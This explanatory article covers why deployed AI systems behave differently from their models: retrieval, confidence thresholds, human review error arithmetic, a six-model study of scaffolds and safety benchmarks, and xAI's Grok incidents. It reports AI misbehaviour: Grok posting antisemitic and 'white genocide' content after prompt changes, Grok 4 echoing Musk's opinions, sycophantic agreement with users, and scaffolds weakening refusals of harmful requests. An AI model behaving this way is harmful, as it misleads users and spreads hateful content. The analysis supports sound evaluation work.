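# Why deployed AI systems behave differently from the models inside them: retrieval, thresholds and human review

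## From model to outcome: the layers of a deployed system

An AI model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or an X-ray image into a risk score. People almost always use a model as part of a larger system, such as a chatbot or a hospital workflow, where other software prepares the model's input and processes its output, and a person often makes the final decision. The same model can therefore do well in one product and badly in another.

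Most published scores come from model-level evaluation, which tests the model alone by scoring its outputs on fixed inputs. System-level evaluation, which tests the whole product or workflow, including the people in it, is less common. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) ran an international pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It found that much current testing work concerns the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath many products. But connecting such a model to an organisation's own data and processes creates more places where something can fail.

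### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant for a refund on a kettle that broke after five weeks. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), which generates text. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes voluntary guidelines for testing such products, and its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) lists the usual components: an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model and an output filter.

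The input filter can delete or anonymise parts of the customer's message. This protects privacy, but if the filter removes the order number, every later step has to work without it.

The next layer is the system prompt, the instructions the operator gives the model before the user's message. The shop might tell the model to keep answers short and never to promise money. Customers usually can't see these instructions. A model that would explain consumer law at length when tested without a system prompt may reply to the shop's customers with two polite sentences and a link.

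Retrieval means searching a document collection and adding the results to the model's input before it answers. It can supply the shop's current returns policy, which the model could not have learned in training. It can also supply last year's policy, and the model may then give a fluent answer based on the wrong document. IMDA points out that an application can answer correctly even when its search step fetched irrelevant documents, so checking the answer alone may not reveal a fault that could give the next customer a wrong answer.

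The model then drafts a reply. In many products it does this inside a scaffold, which is software that splits tasks, calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or combines its answers. A scaffold might let the model look up the order and prepare the payment. This lets the system do more, but it also changes the form its mistakes take. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) uses the example of hallucination, which is fluent but false output. In a customer-service chatbot, this could mean an invented refund policy. A more autonomous system could pay out the wrong refund or report an action it never took.

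An output filter screens the model's draft before the customer reads it. The filter can keep a home address from leaking, but it can also block a good reply because the wording resembles something forbidden.

Many systems then attach a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be right or a case to be positive. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the system acts, flags a case or sends it to a person. (Medical papers call this the operating point.) For example, the shop might pay automatically when the score for "this customer is owed a refund" is high, and send doubtful requests to a review queue for people to decide. When a system withholds its own answer and leaves the decision to a person, researchers call it deferral or selective prediction.

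An employee now approves or rejects the refund. This last step is the only one that moves any money, and it takes time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the experts as a congested queue in which each deferred case waits its turn. In this setup, the system learns the right answer only for the cases it defers, and only after an expert has dealt with them.

### What a threshold does

The sensitivity of a test is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. If 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10 of them have the disease, the test flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 5% of the 990 healthy people, which is about 50. So about 59 people get an alert, and roughly five out of six of them are healthy.

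Raising the threshold, so that only higher scores trigger an alert, might lower sensitivity to 70% and raise specificity to 99%. The test would then flag 7 sick people and about 10 healthy ones, and miss 3 cases instead of 1, even though the model is unchanged. In a breast screening programme, a change in threshold like this would affect both the number of cancers found and the call-back rate, which is the share of screened women asked to return for more tests (called the recall rate in screening papers).

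The proportion of people who have the disease also affects how many alerts are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 had it, the original settings would produce 450 true alerts and only 25 false ones. A test set with that many cases makes the alerts look much more reliable than they will be in a clinic, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A common summary of a model's quality leaves all this out. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in full-length acronyms) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half:

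AUC = P(score of a case > score of a non-case)

This expression does not include a threshold. AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, and moving a threshold does not change that order. Both settings in the example above can therefore belong to one model with one AUC, although one sends 59 people for further tests and the other sends 17. AUC also stays the same when the scores change but their order does not. If an update halved every score on a scale from 0 to 1, AUC would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.6 would stop flagging anyone.

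The halving would ruin calibration, which is how well scores match actual frequencies. When scores are well calibrated, outputs scored 80% are right about 80% of the time. A badly calibrated score can still help choose which cases people should check, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

This ranking can affect how much human review a system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, on 750 clinical audit cases and asked each to state its confidence as a percentage. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.601. To meet a 76% reliability target, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 needed them to review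 39.2%.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy and ranking quality were almost uncorrelated. Some scores were also too coarse to be very useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five distinct confidence values in the whole exercise, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

All these review figures depend on the assumption that review correctly resolves 90% of the cases it receives. Chatrath and colleagues state this assumption but did not measure the rate.

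### When does review help?

Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The operator sends the 1,000 cases with the lowest model confidence to human review, and 300 of the errors are in that group. The other 9,000 cases, including the remaining 200 errors, go through automatically.

This degree of clustering is realistic. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. Its 975 most confident answers contained just 25 errors. That leaves about 64 errors among the remaining 243 answers, or roughly one in four. (A larger model took over the deferred questions there, so the experiment offers no evidence about human reviewers.)

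Two rates describe how the reviewers perform. The catch rate is the share of AI errors in the review queue that reviewers correct. The wrong-overrule rate is the share of correct AI outputs in the queue that they overturn. Even a modest wrong-overrule rate can introduce many errors in this example, because the queue holds 700 correct outputs and only 300 errors, though people who talk about human oversight tend to have the catch rate in mind.

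| Review | Errors outside the queue | Errors left in the queue | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| Perfect reviewers | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 50% catch rate, 5% wrong-overrule rate | 200 | 150 | 35 | 385 |
| 40% catch rate, 20% wrong-overrule rate | 200 | 180 | 140 | 520 |

With the reviewers in the bottom row, the operator would get better results by sending everybody home. They fix 120 errors and introduce 140.

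In general, let *E* be the total number of model errors, *e* the errors in the queue, *k* the correct outputs in the queue, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-overrule rate. Then:

errors after review = *E* − *c* × *e* + *w* × *k*

Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × *k*. In the example, 300 times the catch rate must exceed 700 times the wrong-overrule rate, so the catch rate must be more than about 2.3 times the wrong-overrule rate.

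Reviewers can have a much lower catch rate and still fix more errors than they introduce if the confidence scores pick out errors well. If the operator had chosen the 1,000 cases at random, the queue would hold about 50 errors and 950 correct outputs, and the catch rate would have to be 19 times the wrong-overrule rate. Reviewers who wrongly overrule 5% of correct outputs would then need to catch 95% of the errors to fix as many as they introduce.

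Chatrath and colleagues write the same sum in a different form:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × review success)

Review success here is the share of queued cases that end up right. It is 81.5% for the reviewers in the table's third row and 68% for those in the fourth. The model alone is right on 70% of the queued cases, so the first group improves on the model and the second does worse. To find out whether its reviewers add anything, an organisation has to compare them with the model on the same cases, not with the model's overall accuracy, which is 95% here.

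Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the lowest review success rate at which each system would still meet the 76% target. It was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so the operator of GPT-5.4 would need both more human review and better reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues caution against treating the review success rate as constant, because a threshold that sends fewer cases to people may send harder ones, which may lower the rate.

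### Two thresholds

A system with a single threshold treats all cases on the same side of it the same way. For yes-or-no decisions, a more useful design has two thresholds. The system rejects cases that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to people. In the shop, the system would automatically pay a refund request scoring 0.97, automatically refuse one scoring 0.02 and leave one scoring 0.55 for an employee.

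Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, worked out where the two thresholds should lie. If a case has a calibrated score *p*, the better automatic decision is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. This probability is greatest when *p* is 0.5. So if the goal is overall accuracy and reviewers have time for a fixed number of cases, they should review the cases with scores closest to 0.5. Other goals change the range of scores that should go to review. For example, an operator who cares more about missed cases than about false alarms would extend the range downwards.

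They then simulated batches of 10,000 cases and used F1 as their measure, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases flagged. In the simulation with confident scores at both ends of the scale, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and each further increase in review raised F1 by less. On scores from their own system for matching database records, reviewing fewer than 3% of cases was enough for an F1 above 0.985. This second result is weaker evidence because they had no true labels for those records and calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated.

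Muric and Minton also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they list this as a limitation. Dropping the assumption changes the advice. If the automatic decision on a case has a probability *m* of being wrong, review removes *c* × *m* errors on average and adds *w* × (1 − *m*). It pays only when:

*m* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

If reviewers catch 50% of errors and wrongly overrule 5% of correct decisions, the cut-off is about 9%, so the operator can usefully send them scores between 0.09 and 0.91. If they catch 40% and wrongly overrule 20%, the cut-off is one third, and they should see only scores between 0.33 and 0.67. Weaker reviewers should therefore get fewer cases, though most managers probably wouldn't respond to a rise in errors by cutting back on review. The calculation treats both rates as the same for every case, but they may well be worse on the hardest ones.

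### Why reviewers make mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It includes both following a wrong recommendation and failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning, according to a definition by Mosier and colleagues quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring tools. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

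Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Even a fairly accurate test can cause it. In the screening example, a doctor who follows up every alert finds nothing five times out of six. If the doctor starts to dismiss alerts unread, some of them will be true, and each of those dismissals is a wrong overrule in the terms used above.

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom find. In a simulated baggage search cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They concluded that when targets are rare, searchers become readier to answer "absent", without a reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from other objects.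 Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. Signs of publication bias suggest that the average effect of low prevalence may be somewhat inflated.

These were visual searches, so it is only a guess that the same thing happens to people checking refund decisions or written summaries. The possibility is worrying because a better model makes errors rarer, and its reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of them than reviewers of the previous model did.

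Cases that never reach the queue may carry their own risk. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, hypothesizes that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. If so, a missed case could leave the patient worse off than no AI at all, because a doctor might dismiss a suspicion when no alert appears. This hypothesis is drawn from theory and needs testing.

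### Testing and monitoring the whole system

Government testing bodies have started to write guidance for systems rather than models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns that a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once an organisation adds its own data, filters and retrieval. It advises testing through the same access that users have, with the same tools, filters and stored conversation history, on tasks that resemble the real work. For example, a system that helps with medical records would be tested on summarising real consultations rather than answering multiple-choice questions.

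There is no universal pass mark. The institute suggests identifying failures that would be unacceptable however high the average score, then fixing the system and retesting it until they stop appearing. For the rest, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, similar systems or people doing the same job. The comparison with people is the most relevant to human review because it can show whether the system and its reviewers perform better together than either does alone.

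IMDA describes two ways to find out which layer caused the problem when a system falls short. Testers can examine one component in isolation, for example by checking which documents the search step returns. They can also run the whole system with and without that component and compare the results, which can also reveal interactions that isolated tests would miss.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), found that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It also found that models inside larger workflows present cases that current benchmarks do not measure. The report drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It divides monitoring after release into six kinds: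 functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

Human factors, such as how people respond to a system's output, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also worried about cost and scale. A company can give an AI tool to thousands of new users in a week, but it cannot train reviewers that quickly.

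The hardest practical obstacle may be the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable answers to check outputs against. After release, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, an operator can count how often reviewers disagree with the AI but cannot tell whether a reviewer corrected an error or introduced one, and so cannot tell whether review helps. The 200 errors outside the queue in the worked example are even harder to find, because somebody would have to check a sample of the cases the system accepted. Workshop participants did not agree on who should do this kind of checking, how often, or who would have the authority to act on the results.

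## Six models tested alone and inside agent scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model faced 2,617 test items in four set-ups (a direct call and three scaffolds), for a total of 62,808 answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the rest were 2,000 answers to sycophancy questions that came from the wrong Gemini model, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

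*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a plain-language account of the study's first version, describes the failed comparison that led to the idea. In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same maths test and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how long an answer could be. Gringras, who came to the subject from medicine, borrowed methods from clinical trials. One was pre-registration, which means publicly filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Another was to decide in advance that a difference of less than 2 percentage points was too small to affect a decision about using a model.

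The items came from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with fixed scoring rules:

- BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias. An item might describe two people and ask which of them is bad with computers. Some passages give the answer. Others don't, and the right choice is then an option such as "cannot be determined".
- TruthfulQA (817 items) covers subjects on which many people believe something false.
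- The sycophancy set (500 items) has users describe themselves and their views before asking for the model's opinion. The model passes if it resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 items together) contain 375 harmless requests, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones, which it should refuse.

The first three tests are multiple-choice, so a program can read off the chosen letter. For XSTest and OR-Bench, another language model judged the replies. Depending on the test, a "safe" answer is unbiased, true, independent or suitably helpful, and any average across the four depends on how many items each contributes.

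### How each scaffold works

In ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats the cycle, up to five times in this test. It could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself. The scaffold called the model again only if it had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the answers for which this was recorded. Most ReAct answers therefore came from a single call with a different prompt.

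The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic. One copy of the model drafts an answer, then a second copy, with a different system prompt, checks the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions, and a separate worker call answers each one but receives nothing else from the user. A final call then receives the workers' answers and the original question and picks an option. Companies often use this pattern for long or complicated tasks.

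### The overall results

With direct calls, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to about one extra failure for every 14 questions. The drops under the other two scaffolds were 0.8 points each, well inside the 2-point margin.

| Change from direct calls, in percentage points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
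|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

ReAct and multi-agent look harmless only in the bottom row. Only four of their eight results on single benchmarks met the 2-point standard. Scaffolds also changed scores on TruthfulQA, though Gringras had predicted they wouldn't. Map-reduce improved results on XSTest and OR-Bench, but some models became more willing to comply with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

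### The critic as a reviewer

The multi-agent scaffold resembles human review, except that the reviewer is a model and checks every case. On BBQ it changed right answers to wrong ones, which is the mistake that the wrong-overrule rate measures. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on items where the passage did not give the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on items where it did. If the first drafts were as accurate as the direct answers, the critique must have turned at least a fifth of the right answers on those items into wrong ones.

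A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the critic's instructions affects accuracy. Gringras ran 300 BBQ items and 300 TruthfulQA items through four-call chains that differed only in how strongly the instructions told the model to look for problems. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy moved by less than 4 points in every model. With insistent instructions to look for bias, all six models lost accuracy, from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. On items where the passage gave the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

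Insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA. Llama 4 gained 18.7 points from a baseline of 69.0%, while Opus 4.6 gained only 0.4 points from 98.3%. This fits the fact that a checker can correct more answers when more of them are wrong. The figures are only descriptive because Gringras did not run the statistical tests planned for this part.

A second reviewer may be able to correct the first reviewer's mistakes. In a trial with 150 BBQ items, one agent answered, another checked the answer for bias and a third made the final decision. The bias checker wrongly overruled the first agent 29 times, and the third agent reversed 26 of those decisions without introducing new errors. Accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 80.7% for a version without the third agent, although Gringras is not certain that the reversals caused the whole improvement.

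### What the workers never saw

To explain the much larger loss under map-reduce, Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 runs with three of the models. Half of the original questions contained lettered answer options. Those options reached every final call that needed them, but only 8 of 423 worker inputs contained any, because the splitting step had left them out.

The workers were therefore answering a different question. For example, the right answer to a BBQ item may be "cannot be determined", but a worker that receives only the sub-question "Which of the two is more likely to be bad with computers?" isn't given that option and may name a person. The final call then has to match that answer to a list the worker wasn't given. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased choices on items without a clear answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce, though it isn't certain how much of that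 rise came from the missing options.

Gringras tested the explanation by giving the options back to the workers, using 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items.

| Correct answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

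Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 correct answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to zero for Llama 4. Some of the recovery may come from the instructions, because the restored version also told workers to take the options into account.

Other comparisons support the explanation. Asking the models to reason at length in a single call, with the options in view, changed accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points on 200 items, so longer reasoning alone doesn't reproduce the loss. Gringras also tested the map-reduce tool in LangChain, a software kit for building AI agents. This tool shows each worker the original question. On the same 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy fell 4 points with LangChain's tool and 28 points with the study's own version.

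### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce hardly changed the average share of independent answers on the sycophancy items, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%, because large changes in two models nearly cancelled out. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models each moved by less than 5 points.

The splitting step may be responsible here too. If a user who describes themselves as a lifelong conservative asks about taxes, the splitter could write a neutral sub-question about the effects of a tax cut, or one about what suits a conservative voter. Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's politics, values and opinions, and found them in 50.4% of Opus 4.6's cases but only 25.8% of Llama 4's. Opus 4.6 answered independently 18.7% of the time when these details were present and 46.0% when they were absent.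 For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%.

If this is right, losing context can help as well as harm. A worker that isn't given the user's beliefs can't flatter the user by agreeing with them, but one that isn't given the answer options may get a factual question wrong. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items where a model repeats the user's opinions may simply be those with the strongest pressure to agree.

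### The same questions without options

Because of the missing options, Gringras ran a separate experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 items twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in their own words. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

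The test format could even change which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led on the multiple-choice sycophancy items with 57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 led on the open-ended version with 75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Part of the difference may come from the marking. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, but a language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would raise their scores. Scores fell on MMLU, which makes it less likely that the judge was lenient throughout, but it had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on some of them. A stronger check would be to have people re-mark the answers without knowing the format.

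*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reported a 16.2-point gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ, but the revised study puts it at 4.8 points. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. The earlier account concluded that the scaffold result "was actually a format finding".

Removing the answer options raised safety scores in the format experiment, but scores fell when map-reduce hid the options from the workers. The difference may be that every call in the format experiment saw the whole question. Each item also went through a version of map-reduce without the splitting step, which scored about the same as a direct call: 772 correct out of 1,100 for both in multiple-choice form, and 837 against 843 in open-ended form. So calling a model several times did little harm when each call had the full question.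 The drop more likely came from the workers and the final call working on different questions.

### Do scaffolds change safety?

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explained. The type of scaffold accounted for 0.5% and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%, about 33 times as much. The small scaffold share doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter. Each answer is either a pass or a fail, so answers vary a great deal within any set-up, and a fall of 7 points in one set-up out of four produces a share of only about 0.5%. The benchmark share is large mainly because, with direct calls, the models passed 90.8% of BBQ items and only 33.8% of sycophancy items. That gap reflects how hard or strict the tests are more than what causes unsafe behaviour.

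The effect can be very large for a particular product. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Gringras therefore argues for publishing a separate result for each model, benchmark and scaffold. One analysis tested whether a single combined safety score could rank the models reliably. It gave a coefficient of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the interval, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to tell whether such a score would be useless or quite good.

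The evidence is strong that this version of map-reduce made these models fail more of these test items. The result held in all 18 main variations of the analysis, which left out different models or benchmarks or treated unreadable answers differently. The evidence is much weaker that scaffolds in general make models less safe, or that map-reduce changed how inclined a model was to give a biased or false answer. A good part of the loss disappeared when the workers received information that the scaffold had left out.

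A wrong answer caused by missing information is still wrong for the user. A splitter that drops the answer options might also drop a patient's allergy or the date of a contract. The study did not test this, but it seems more important for a real product than losing the letters A to D, which may not matter much outside tests because people rarely send a chatbot lettered options. Gringras recommends that auditors check what the worker calls receive instead of assuming that they receive the original instructions.

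*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) found large effects from scaffold design by using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly generates variations and keeps the promising ones, to look for better multi-agent scaffolds. When the search was for safer designs, the scaffolds it found raised performance on safety benchmarks by 79.4% on average, while keeping or improving the models' other abilities. This is consistent with the small average effects of ReAct and the critic, which were ordinary designs that nobody had tuned for these tests. However, a search guided by benchmark scores may find designs that work better on the benchmark than they do for users.

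### How far the results reach

All four benchmarks are proxies that test for bias, flattery, false beliefs and needless refusals, which are easier to measure than help with weapons or deliberate deception by a model. The study doesn't show whether scaffolds affect those more serious risks in the same way. The scaffolds were also simpler than most products, with no retrieval or memory, and ReAct had no access to outside information. Checks on commercial agent software used only small samples.

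Gringras also disclosed a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, had built much of the test software, so small choices about wording or how to read an answer could have favored it. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the analysis shrinks the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the loss remains clear. The small losses under ReAct and multi-agent are no longer statistically significant. A repeat with software built by another model would be more convincing.

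In one side experiment, the software for reading answers looked for a single capital letter and mistook the word "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" for a chosen option. This created an apparent gap of 48 points between two commercial agent kits. Somebody found the bug by reading the replies next to their scores, and the gap fell to 15 points once Gringras corrected it. The main study used a different program that accepted only valid letters.

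### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford make a general argument from the same problem. Their subject is alignment, or how well an AI system does what people want and need it to do. They distinguish four levels of evidence: how developers trained the model, what it answers to fixed inputs, how it behaves over a conversation, and how the whole system works inside an organisation. They argue that a claim about one level needs evidence from that level.

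Their argument starts from a formula:

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

Here *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around the model, such as prompts, retrieval and tools, and *C* is the setting, including the users and the oversight. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first reply, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it answers. *M* is identical, so testing *M* alone cannot reveal any difference between the two systems, even though one may be much safer for patients.

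Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties, and their agreement was high (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). All 16 scored 0 for verification support, or testing whether a system helps people check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions or giving sources. Fifteen scored 0 for testing whether users can steer how the model reaches an answer. The exception, a test of agents that use tools under company rules, scored 1.

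The gap matters for human review because a reviewer who gets a bare answer has little to check it against. Some of the zeros depend on a strict reading. One coder gave the benchmark HELM a point because it measures explanations, but the two coders settled on 0 because those measures serve researchers, not users. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different list of properties would give different results. They also consider the objection that companies already monitor their products directly, and reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether its users can spot a mistake.

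Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether a change outside the model could supply the missing help. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four conditions, producing 180 transcripts. The researchers call the conditions scaffolds, but each was a system prompt. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The other three told the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders scored the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them.

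On the 12 questions that left out important details, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama 4 Scout did best with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and scored 0.50 with the verification prompt, although the differences between its scores were not statistically significant. An operator who had seen the prompt work with Claude could add it to a product built on GPT-4o and see no improvement.

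The test is small, with only 12 transcripts behind each average, and the GPT-4o result is a little odd. In an example elsewhere in the paper, which was not part of the test, GPT-4o states its confidence, lists its assumptions and suggests a blood test when given the verification prompt. The coders scored only whether a reply offered help with checking. Nobody measured whether the suggested checks were sound, or whether a person who followed them would have caught an error.

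## Consumer chatbots: hidden instructions, safeguards and test interfaces

The researchers in these experiments wrote the system prompts, so they knew exactly what they had told each model. Users of a commercial chatbot usually don't know its instructions, which the company can change at any time. Nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so any review is up to the user.

### Grok on X

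Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This went on for several hours, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the reply bot. In the statement, which IT-Online quoted, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, but Neowin noted that xAI did not say who that was. xAI didn't disclose the wording of the change either. When users asked Grok, it replied that its instructions told it to accept the genocide as real, even in answers to unrelated questions. That matches the posts, but language models can make up explanations of their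 own behaviour, so it is weak evidence.

Around the same time, Grok also generated responses questioning how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change caused this. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok constantly.

Less than two months later it happened again, and the posts were worse. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "upstream" code, which runs before the model receives its input, added old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then froze Grok's account on X, although people could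 still use the chatbot privately.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and a third told it to reply "just like a human". These instructions might have produced nothing worse than a rude joke in reply to an ordinary post, but they also directed the bot to match the tone and language of an extremist one.

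xAI attributed the July posts to the system prompt and not to the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. This is plausible as an account of what changed that night. It doesn't show that the model played no part, because none of the instructions that Storyboard18 lists mentions Jews or Hitler. Another model might have copied a user's sarcasm and still refused to praise Nazis. A change in the software can set off something that was already possible in the model.

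Outsiders could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to several models. But a faithful replay would also need the code and the version of Grok that were running on 7 July, and only xAI had those. The published prompts let anyone read the standing instructions and follow changes to them, but they don't prove that the live product sends the model only that text. According to xAI, the July instructions came in through a change to other code.

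In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what checks xAI had added after May, and whether evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown any warning signs. xAI blamed a later update, made on 7 July. If the 4 July update also changed Grok's behaviour, nobody outside the company could say how much each update contributed.

The posts then caused another problem in Grok 4, a newer version. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and matched its answer to that. xAI changed the prompts to stop both behaviors. A test of the model without web search would have missed the surname problem.

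### Seven chatbots on voting

Anyone could see that something had gone wrong in Grok's case, but a voter has no reason to doubt a wrong registration deadline, because it looks just like a correct one.

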